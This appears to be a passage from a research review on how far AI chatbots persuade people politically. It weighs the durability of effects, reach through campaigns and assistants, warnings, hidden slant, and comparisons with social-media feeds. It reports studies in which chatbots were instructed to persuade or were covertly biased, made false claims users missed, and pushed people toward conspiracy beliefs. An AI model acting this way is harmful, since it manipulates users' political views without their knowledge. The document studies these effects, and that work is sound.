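Summaries of the American trial usually report that a third of the effect survived. This figure comes from a different calculation. Lin and colleagues took each person's change right after the conversation and estimated how much of it was still there at the follow-up:

later change = *b* × immediate change

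The researchers found a *b* of 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). They prefer this method because a direct comparison between the groups has little statistical power once most of an effect has faded, and their simulations support that. But the method counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. Someone who used the conversation to sort out their own thoughts, and ended up further from the chatbot's position, adds to *b* just as much as someone the chatbot persuaded. If the two kinds of change fade at different rates, *b* will not describe the chatbot's effect. The direct comparison avoids this problem, but it cannot rule out that the effect had disappeared entirely.

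In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on attitudes answered again, most of them ten months after their conversations. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, with a range of 3% to 26% if the ends of the interval are divided by 12.9. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders' (0.5 to 2.4). People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up.

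Between them, the follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and much more slowly later. If it shrank at a constant rate, with 39% surviving each month, then after only five months there would be

12.9 × 0.39⁵ ≈ 0.1 points

left, and after ten months practically nothing. The measured 1.9 points is far more. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but a small lasting remainder fits the data better than steady decay. On a scale with an SD of 25, it would be about 0.08 SD.

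Changes in other kinds of belief may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI talk people out of conspiracy theories, contacted them again two months later, and described the reduction in belief as durable. Their participants had changed their minds about whether something had happened, and perhaps few people around them were arguing the opposite, whereas people hear new arguments about immigration or taxes every week.

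The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the human persuaders did. One might have expected its effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages left people less time to think of counterarguments, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with little scrutiny tend not to last.

### Paid attention, polite answers and missing opponents

The most serious objection to applying these results to ordinary life is that the participants were online workers paid to take part. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, they could have stopped after two turns without losing any money, and they averaged seven. So the conversations were not a chore, but the participants had already sat down to do a survey. No persuasion trial with recruited participants can show how many people would seek out such a conversation on their own.

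Another objection is that people may say what they think the researchers want to hear. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the trials by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could easily guess which answer would please. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply that politeness can hardly explain an effect that is still there months later. Their comparison between persuaders also weakens the objection, since participants had the same reason to be polite to all of them, yet the AI moved them nearly three times as far as ordinary online workers did.

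These replies show that some of the effect is real, but not how much. If half of the 12.9 points were due to politeness, the true immediate effect would be about 6.5 points, and the 1.9 points left at the end would be 29% of it instead of 14%. This uncertainty matters less than it seems for a forecast of lasting change, because the researchers measured the 1.9 points directly. It matters more if a forecaster multiplies a large immediate effect from one study by a persistence rate from another.

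Vargiu and Nai note that the experiments lack an opposing side. Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side and can ignore whoever they like. None of the four main studies had two chatbots argue opposite sides to the same person. Lin and colleagues used chatbots on opposing sides, but each participant talked to only one. The effects of two equally strong sides might cancel out, as those of opposing political ads can. An opponent might also point out false claims, which participants rarely noticed on their own.

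The small effect in the Harris and Trump trial is some indication that opposing messages limit persuasion, since both campaigns had been arguing for months before any participant talked to a chatbot. The evidence is indirect, because party loyalty would also make those opinions hard to change. But it suggests that the large effects on obscure policies would shrink if those policies became the subject of a real campaign.

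### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion matters less if people don't act on it. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured action through donations to Save the Children. Participants talked with an AI, talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or had a neutral chat. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

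*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petitions also rose, by 0.15 SD in the second experiment.

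The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques increased signing by 23.7 points. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment.

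Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that earlier findings about opinions may therefore be of little use for predicting behavior. This is reasonable when the question is which technique works best, but the correlations are less informative than they look. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in the number of signatures they produced, so there was little variation to explain. On average, the conversations changed both opinions and behavior, so the result does not mean that they change one without the other.

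A better reason to separate opinion change from signing is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. The American election trial shows a similar split. Vargiu and Nai note that preferences moved most among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. But for supporters of either candidate, the stated likelihood of voting rose by about two points when the chatbot was on their side and hardly changed when it was on the other side. AI could therefore affect an election by getting more of one side to vote, even if average opinion stayed the same, and a forecast of average opinion would miss that effect.

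### What a warning does

People may also become more wary of AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (37 to 60%). Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no further difference. General trust in AI hardly fell, so participants did not simply stop believing chatbots.

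The reduction is less certain when measured in points. It was 1.8 points in the first experiment, which was about housing policy. In the second, which covered 15 political topics, the general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance, and the more specific one by 3.5. Neither experiment included a group that had no persuasive conversation, so some of the 8.4-point change among unwarned participants may have been ordinary drift. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the persuasion than it appears to have. For example, if opinions move by 8 points, 2 of which are drift, a warning that removes 4 points cuts the total change by half but the persuasion by two thirds.

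Participants' wish to please the researchers could bias the result in the opposite direction. Someone who has just read that an AI may manipulate them can guess that the researchers hope to see resistance, and may report less change than occurred. A follow-up some months later would help settle this, but Orchinik and Rand questioned people only right after the conversation.

The warning seems to work by making people aware of a motive. Merely labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in a study that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite. If awareness of a motive is what matters, warnings would help most against a chatbot that a campaign runs openly, and less against a general assistant that people consult for advice and do not suspect of taking sides. Orchinik and Rand also tested the warning before only a single conversation, and people might soon stop reading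 a notice that appears above every chat.

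## How often AI persuasion reaches people outside experiments

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk with the AI. Outside experiments, AI political persuasion can reach people by three routes. A campaign or a covert influence operation may send a chatbot to voters. People may ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT about politics. Or an assistant may have a built-in slant that affects its ordinary answers, without anyone intending to persuade. The evidence on how many people are reached is much better for some routes than for others.

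### Campaigns that send a chatbot to voters

Voters have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it, and campaigns spend heavily just to get their attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of this step by trying to get Americans to talk with a political chatbot.

They recruited people in three ways. Meta ads that simply invited people to chat cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, or $3.68 per conversation including about 5 cents to run the model. Ads that offered $1 for chatting cost $2.64 per conversation. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost about $2.39.

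In one of the researchers' experiments, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. Dividing the cost per conversation by this lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded person, which is about $48 on Prolific ($2.39 ÷ 0.05) and $53 or $74 through Meta. The researchers put the cost for ordinary video ads at $100, so chatbots look cheaper.

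This conclusion depends on an assumption that favors the chatbot. People watch ads less attentively at home than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's measured effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. An ad costs about 5 cents per view and had the same 5-point effect after a month, so

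cost per person persuaded = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × share of the effect that survives)

| Share of the ad's effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded by ads |
|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert answer, used in the study) | $100 |
| 2.1% | $48, the same as the cheapest chatbot |
| 14% (median expert answer) | $7 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.67 |

With the median answer, ads cost about one-seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Both are good reasons, but they also apply to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance, and they noticed that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

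The cost estimates also depend on other assumptions. The 5-point effect of the "ad" comes from a three-minute video, which is much longer than most ads. A conversation in which the user sends only one message is a weaker treatment than the one in the experiment, where people typically wrote four. Counting only the 73 of 102 paid conversations on Meta that had at least two messages raises the cost to about $73 per person persuaded. The paper calls the people persuaded "votes", but the experiment measured support for a tuition policy, which changes more easily than a vote.

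The more robust finding is how few people took up the offer. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad with the $1 payment, 73 wrote two or more messages, or about 0.9%. Showing the ad to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce some 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Averaged over everyone who saw the ad, the effect would be

0.0088 × 5 ≈ 0.04 percentage points

Even this may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

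*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study has nearly the same cost estimates. The study's chatbots were versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, which were no more persuasive than the videos. Newer models outperformed a campaign ad in the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le. If the lasting effect grew in proportion to the immediate one, from 13 to about 20 percentage points, the average would still rise only from 0.04 to 0.07, because 99% of the audience never starts the conversation. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Smithsonian Magazine that it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

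Text messages may be a cheaper way to reach people. US campaigns send billions of them each election cycle, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations. One of these reports is a case study by a firm called Convos about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. But there is no public count of how many voters have replied to such systems or how long they kept talking. The conversations that produced the large experimental effects lasted a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

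### How people judge AI outreach

Voters' dislike of AI might also limit what campaigns can do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether its stated aim was to inform or to persuade.

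On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot as less acceptable than the human campaigner, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also thought worse of the organization behind the chatbot, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. An open intention to persuade also put people off, and it increased their sense that their freedom was under threat by far more than the use of AI did.

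Using a chatbot did not make people less willing to take part. The difference was 0.02 points in the United States (−0.17 to 0.21) and −0.03 in the United Kingdom (−0.21 to 0.14). With an SD of about 2 points, these intervals rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, so it might reach some people whom canvassers miss.

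Average willingness was 3.6 on the seven-point scale in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, just below the midpoint. These averages are hard to reconcile with the 0.9% of people who talked to Chen's chatbot for a dollar. The survey question was hypothetical, and it is much easier to express interest than to stop scrolling. The experiment is therefore good evidence on whether AI does worse than a human campaigner, but poor evidence on how many people would talk to either.

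The disapproval also depends on people knowing that they are dealing with AI, and a covert operation would not tell them. Hiding the AI might not make the operation much more persuasive, though. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that posed as a human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

### People who ask an assistant about politics

In February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for politics depend heavily on how the survey question is asked.

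*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the lowest figure, 8%, which Pew found shortly before the midterms. The other figures come from an earlier Pew survey, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and from Verasight's survey of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

| What people said they did | When | Share |
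|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | October 2026 | 8% of adults |
| Use chatbots to get news | February 2026 | 13% of adults |
| Expect to seek election information from chatbots | before the 2026 midterms | 15% of voters |
| Use chatbots at least sometimes to learn about politics | April 2026 | up to 44% of adults |

The 44% figure includes everyone except the 56% who said they never do this. Because the estimates range from 8% to 44%, a forecast that multiplies reach by effect will vary more than fivefold depending on which one it uses. The surveys are compatible, since someone who once asked ChatGPT what a filibuster is belongs in the 44% but probably not in the 8%. The figures also leave out people who see AI-written answers in a search engine without looking for them.

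*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* reports that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That 40% is about 3.2% of U.S. adults, or roughly 8 million people. The survey included only 427 of these chatbot users, so the 40% has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots for election information (11%) than older adults (4%).

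In the Verasight survey, 63% said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide on a candidate.

Company logs record what people do, so they don't rely on people's memory. In the Claude data that Free Systems analyzed, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

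The 3% and Pew's 40% measure different things. Pew counted people who had asked for suggestions at least once, while Free Systems classified conversations by their main result. The Claude data also come from April and May, when most Americans were not yet choosing between candidates.

Elections increase political use. Free Systems compared eight states with enough data that held primaries in May with 22 states that voted later. The primaries raised the political share of conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Only two of 210 topics rose more in the May states, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts used the increase in Oregon, where turnout was high, to project that politics would make up about 0.7% of conversations in November.

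Using these logs to estimate reach has two problems. First, few people use Claude. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos estimated from surveys that between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults used it in a given week in March and April 2026. Second, the share of conversations about politics doesn't show how many people have them. If half a percent of conversations are political, every user might ask about politics once in 200 conversations, or one user in 200 might talk about nothing else, and the published data don't distinguish between these cases.

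Explanations can also change opinions. In most of the persuasion experiments, supplying information was among the most effective strategies. One reader of the Free Systems analysis pointed out that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they requested may influence them more than one a researcher shows them. This is plausible, but opinions could move in either direction. If an assistant gives balanced answers, some people will move left and others right, and average opinion may hardly change.

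### Slant that nobody intended as persuasion

Average opinion would move if an assistant's ordinary answers consistently favored one side. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports an experiment in which deliberately biased chatbots often persuaded people by changing how a topic was framed. A chatbot might, for example, discuss a tax in terms of fairness or growth without recommending a position. The experiment tests what a slanted assistant could do, but because the researchers built in the bias, it doesn't measure how slanted the assistants on the market are.

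*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter, Lai and colleagues, is about the political leanings that AI models already have. The researchers had voters talk with models about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views, citing this paper and a 2026 study of chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade.

The design makes it difficult to say how much of any shift comes from the model's slant. The control group answered five political questions instead of talking with an AI, so the two groups differed both in whether they had a conversation and in what the model told them. Potter, Lai and colleagues also asked participants how much the conversation had influenced them. These answers are a poor guide because, as Chen and colleagues note, people's impressions of how persuasive a message is rarely match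 its measured effect.

A better test would give people the same assistant with a left slant, a right slant or no slant, without telling them which, and let them use it for their own purposes for several months. No published experiment has done this, so the effect of an assistant's existing slant on regular users has not been measured. This gap is serious because such slant could reach more people than any other route of AI persuasion.

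Developers say they try to prevent slant. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures political bias in Claude and says that answers should be balanced. But when Chen, Kalla and Le had models argue for and against the same policies, the arguments for the Democratic position moved people substantially more than those for the Republican one. The models were not necessarily biased, because the Democratic arguments on those particular policies may be stronger or less familiar. Even so, an assistant that gave both sides equal space on these issues might move average opinion to the left.

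Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that companies could deliberately give one side of a contest an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Such a decision would reach every user at once and add no cost per conversation.

### When exposure matters more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach varies far more between messages than persuasive power does, which fits the shortage of willing listeners. Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and moves each by 0.1 points, or 100 points in total. A post three times as persuasive would produce 300 points, but one that reached a hundred times as many people would produce 10,000.

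The argument works best for messages that compete for attention, such as posts, ads and campaign chatbots, and less well for a general assistant, whose audience is roughly the same whichever way its answers lean. If reach is fixed, doubling the slant doubles the total effect, and persuasiveness becomes the main thing to measure. A slant that moved Pew's 8% by half a point would shift the national average by 0.04 points. That is about twice the national effect of advertising Chen's chatbot to half the country, although the two figures are not on quite the same scale.

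The total effect also depends on whether a message stays persuasive as it reaches more people. A campaign could reach far more people by replacing a 14-minute conversation with a two-line text, but it would lose most of what made the conversation persuasive. A million views will also usually have more effect when spread across a million people than across 10,000, because a person's hundredth view adds little to the first.

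Finally, more exposure changes average opinion only if the effects mostly point the same way, which those of opposing campaigns' ads do not.

### What observers saw in elections since 2024

Reports from recent elections cover how people used AI much more than they cover its effects. In an assessment of its own product, Anthropic analyzed conversations with Claude around the 2024 US election and judged that the potential for abuse was low, partly because Claude produced only text and could not make fake videos. During the 2025 elections in Portugal, people on X brought the chatbot Grok into public political arguments, according to research that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite.

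Ordinary voters openly used AI assistants in the 2026 US midterms. Free Systems quotes a July *New York Times* report about people who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them out. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described the same practice in October, during early voting. McQue reported that chatbots gave some wrong answers about voting.

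None of these reports measures how many votes changed. It is tempting to conclude that the effect must have been small, since no election result has an obvious AI-shaped oddity in it. That would be a mistake, because an effect of a realistic size would be invisible. Even a shift of 5 points in the same direction among the 8% who used chatbots for election information would move average opinion by only 0.4 points. To detect that on a scale with an SD of 25, two surveys before and after would each need *n* people, where

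1.96 × 25 × √(2/*n*) = 0.4, so *n* ≈ 30,000

Even then, the surveys would pick up everything else that happened in between, from the economy to the candidates' ads.

Comparing places is also harder for chatbots than for Fox News, because Fox News reached neighboring towns in different years, while chatbots became available across the United States at nearly the same time. Comparing users with nonusers doesn't solve the problem, because users are younger and would vote differently even without chatbots. The Free Systems comparison of primary dates shows that researchers can find useful differences in timing, but it measured only how often people asked about politics.

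A better estimate would need several figures that are not public. For campaigns and covert operations, these are how many people held a real conversation with a chatbot and which way it pushed them. For general assistants, they are the share of users who discuss politics in a given month, the slant of the answers those users received, and how they would have voted without those answers. Companies could calculate some of these figures from their logs, but estimating how users would have voted requires an experiment, such as randomly giving some voters access to an assistant before an election.

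If there are effects, they are probably easiest to produce in local races, where voters know little and pollsters rarely ask. One reader of the Free Systems analysis described using chatbots for contests such as county council elections, which the news hardly covers. Suppose 3.2% of voters in such a race ask an assistant whom to choose, and it always suggests the same candidate. If half of them follow the suggestion, and half of those would have picked that candidate anyway, then

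3.2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8%

of voters switch. In a two-candidate race that changes the margin by 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close contest without leaving any trace in national opinion.

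## Which findings about feeds carry over to AI conversations

Nobody has measured how much AI conversations change opinion outside experiments, so forecasters have to decide how far they can rely on evidence from social media instead. An assistant that occasionally answers a question about politics has quite a lot in common with a Facebook feed, so findings about feeds are more likely to carry over to it than to a campaign chatbot that argues for one side, which has little in common with a feed.

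### The record of past alarms

Those who would give the platform results heavy weight argue that earlier alarms exceeded the measured effects. After the 2016 election, for example, Americans learned that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, had reached as many as 126 million people on Facebook. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds, or one in 25,000. At that rate, someone who saw 267 posts a day, like the control group in the trial on like-minded sources, would have seen one about every three months. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and researchers found no link between that exposure and changes in attitudes.

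Budak and colleagues conclude from many such cases that most people see little false or extremist content, and that those who see a lot of it usually sought it out. They also think much of the evidence that social media causes polarization is correlational.

Simon and Altay (2025) extend the argument to generative AI in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They find that AI mattered far less in the 2024 elections than familiar problems such as politicians' own lies, although commentators had warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They see the warnings as part of a recurring cycle of panics about new technologies. People also tend to believe that propaganda influences others more than themselves, which would make such fears common whether or not they are justified.

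This record is a good reason to discount alarming predictions in general, but weaker evidence about conversational AI. Budak and colleagues reviewed research on false and extremist content, and a chatbot that argues for a tax cut with accurate figures produces neither. They also call the question of how social media affects society as a whole "probably unanswerable", so the alarms they criticize went beyond the evidence but were not necessarily wrong. The record would be less reassuring if it included cable news, since Fox News seems to have influenced votes.

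The 2024 elections were also a poor test of whether conversations with AI persuade people. Many of the warnings were about fake videos and targeted misinformation, and in a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of respondents used generative AI for political news.

### Limits on persuasion in any medium

A better argument for giving the 2020 experiments heavy weight in forecasts about AI is based on why attempts at mass persuasion so often fail. People already have opinions, pay little attention to politics and also hear from the other side. If these facts explain the null results on Facebook, and AI changes none of them, AI should also have trouble changing opinions.

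Prior attitudes strongly limit persuasion in major elections. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on votes in US general elections. Kalla and Broockman's nine new experiments also averaged zero. Conversations with AI show a similar limit. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, a smaller shift than chatbots produce on less familiar questions.

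But an existing opinion can't protect people on subjects where they don't have one. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes how researchers tested slanted chatbots on subjects such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900, because few people would have strong views on them, and found that the chatbots had a significant influence. Even people with an opinion may change it when the subject is a policy rather than a famous candidate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that 48% of British participants who had opposed a policy supported it right after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

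Attention is also scarce. Simon and Altay call it the main bottleneck for AI-generated content, because voters already receive more political messages than they can take in. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere. This is a serious problem for campaign chatbots. When researchers advertised one, hardly anyone chose to talk to it. It is less of a problem for a general assistant, because someone who asks what a ballot measure would do is already paying attention. Scarce attention therefore limits how often people ask about politics more than how closely they read the answer.

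The third limit is rival messages. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that anyone an AI persuades in one direction is likely to meet arguments for the other, and that whatever led them to their original belief will influence them again. Simon and Altay also doubt that repetition alone would overcome these obstacles. They cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, or about three a day, with minimal impact. The ads ran for more than twice as long as any of the 2020 trials. However, the result they quote is about turnout, so it doesn't show whether the ads changed the minds of people who would have voted anyway.

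Rival messages can limit persuasion only where they exist. A presidential race has many, but a proposal to change college tuition rules may have none until a campaign takes it up. Rival messages may also be scarce in countries with few independent news outlets, where Budak and colleagues think social media may have larger effects. Simon and Altay restrict their argument to broadly democratic systems.

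### Whether AI loosens these limits

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI is more persuasive than human experts, but they agree with the skeptics that it "does not obviously remove" the limits that prior attitudes and attention place on persuasion. Their follow-up supports this, since most of the effect had disappeared after five to ten months.

AI could weaken a limit on persuasion without removing it, though. The AI's effect was still measurable at the follow-up, while the human persuaders' was not. Stafford, who is not worried about AI persuasion, points out that conversation was already a very persuasive way to communicate, but that before AI, a person had to hold every conversation.

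Some of the skeptics' other reasons have also weakened since they wrote. In July 2025, Simon and Altay fairly observed that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Newer models have outperformed a campaign video and champion debaters. Simon and Altay also suggested that AI may persuade best when its claims are true, since a chatbot that talked people out of false conspiracy theories did not reduce belief in a true one. But later research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues shows that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

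Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, which would reduce the models' influence. That could happen over several years, but the experiments show little sign of it so far. Participants rarely noticed false claims, and knowing that a text comes from an AI does not seem to make readers more wary. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

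The limits on persuasion are therefore a good reason to expect lasting effects far smaller than the immediate ones. But the numbers from Facebook may need adjusting for AI conversations, because how much each limit reduces persuasion depends on the subject and on how people come to the conversation.

### What a measure of polarization can miss

One argument for giving the platform results little weight is that a feed mixes posts from both sides, so its effects can cancel out, while a chatbot instructed to defend a policy pushes everyone who talks to it in the same direction. Most of the main outcomes measured in 2020 are badly suited to detecting such a push.

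Issue polarization is the clearest example. Allcott and colleagues combined people's opinions on eight subjects, including immigration, policing and mask requirements, into a score that was higher the more people agreed with their own party. They left out independents who leaned towards neither party. The table shows how such a score responds to two different changes in opinion on a policy that Democrats favor.

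| Average support for the policy, 0–100 | Democrats | Republicans | Both parties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone moves 10 points towards the policy | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Each party moves 10 points towards its own side | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

The gap misses the first kind of change entirely and registers only the second, which leaves average opinion where it was.

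The cancellation is exact only if the parties are equally large. If Democrats make up a share *d* of the sample and everyone moves *s* points towards the Democratic side, Democrats come to agree more with their party by *s* points and Republicans less by *s* points:

change in issue polarization = *d* × *s* − (1 − *d*) × *s* = (2*d* − 1) × *s*

With 55% Democrats, the score changes by a tenth of the shift. Ruling out changes in issue polarization above 0.04 SD would then rule out only directional shifts above roughly 0.4 SD, or 10 points on a scale with an SD of 25, which is about as large as the immediate effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI. The score would change more if only one party moved, but a precise null result for polarization still puts only a loose limit on directional change.

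Affective polarization has a similar limitation, since it compares feelings about the two parties and does not measure views on policy. Of the eight main outcomes in the deactivation trials, only Trump favorability and the Trump vote avoid this problem, and most Americans had already made up their minds about him. The 2020 trials therefore provide strong evidence about directional shifts in opinions of a famous politician, but very little about such shifts in opinions on policy.

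### Comparing the features one by one

The table breaks the comparison between feeds and AI into six features. It gives two judgments on each, one for a chatbot that argues for one side and one for an assistant that gives balanced answers. "For" means the feature makes the platform results a better guide.

| Feature | One-sided chatbot | Balanced assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Against | For |
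| Dose | Against | For |
| Interactivity | Slightly against | Slightly against |
| Choice of exposure | For | Mixed |
| Duration | For, with reservations | For, with reservations |
| Outcome | For on famous candidates, against on policies | For on famous candidates, against on policies |

Feeds and conversations with a persuasive AI differ greatly in dose. Politics was a small part of a typical Facebook feed in 2020, and people who left the platform still got political information from other sources almost as often as the control group did. A conversation with a persuasive AI is entirely about politics, and in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues it contained about 37 factual claims.

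A Facebook user who sees about 18 political posts a day would see roughly 630 in five weeks. If these were spread evenly over 20 subjects, there would be about 32 posts on each, with some on either side. A claim made in a conversation is not equivalent to a post, but one AI conversation could easily contain more argument for one side of an issue than five weeks of Facebook.

In ordinary use, though, the amount of political content people see is a reason to expect the feed findings to carry over. Political content appears in between 0.5% and 4% of conversations with assistants, depending on the data, which is a smaller share than in Facebook feeds. People also use assistants mostly for other things, as they did Facebook.

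**Interactivity** matters less than one might think, even though a chatbot, unlike a post in a feed, can answer the particular objection that keeps someone from agreeing. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4 argue against the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read a message tailored to them, and the rest had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

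This seems to conflict with the British experiments, where a conversation had about one and a half times the effect of a short written message. But Argyle and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a message moves people by 2.5 points and conversation adds half as much again, the difference is only

2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points

and the study could easily have missed it. Conversation probably does help, then, but most of the effect would remain without it. Since a feed can carry a written message too, interactivity is only a modest reason to expect different results from AI.

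The platform trials are a more realistic guide than the AI experiments to a campaign chatbot's average effect across the public, because most voters will ignore such a chatbot. People in the platform trials used their feeds at home and scrolled past whatever bored them, so the results already account for inattention. The AI experiments began with people who had agreed to take a paid survey.

Simon and Altay expect people to avoid AI systems whose politics they dislike, just as many conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia. If so, audiences would sort themselves much as they do on social media, and the effects on the two sides might partly cancel out. But people can avoid a slant only if they notice it. In the experiment on obscure topics, researchers added hidden instructions to participants' messages, such as to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat", and did not warn participants that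 the model might be biased. A user who wants a quick fact may not look for bias either.

The platform trials provide better evidence about duration than most AI experiments, because they followed people through weeks or months of everyday use, while most AI experiments last one sitting. The trials suggest that a long series of small exposures does not necessarily add up to a large effect. Budak and colleagues similarly argue that misinformation's effects on attitudes usually fade too quickly to accumulate in people who see little of it.

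Repeating a claim can also strengthen or weaken belief in it. Simon and Altay cite research in which repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. An assistant has no party label to provoke such resistance, which is one reason for caution in applying findings about feeds to assistants. Another is that most of the 2020 trials took something away from long-standing users, whereas assistants are still bringing new material to new users. The X experiment in which people switched the algorithm on is closer to that situation, and it found a shift in opinion.

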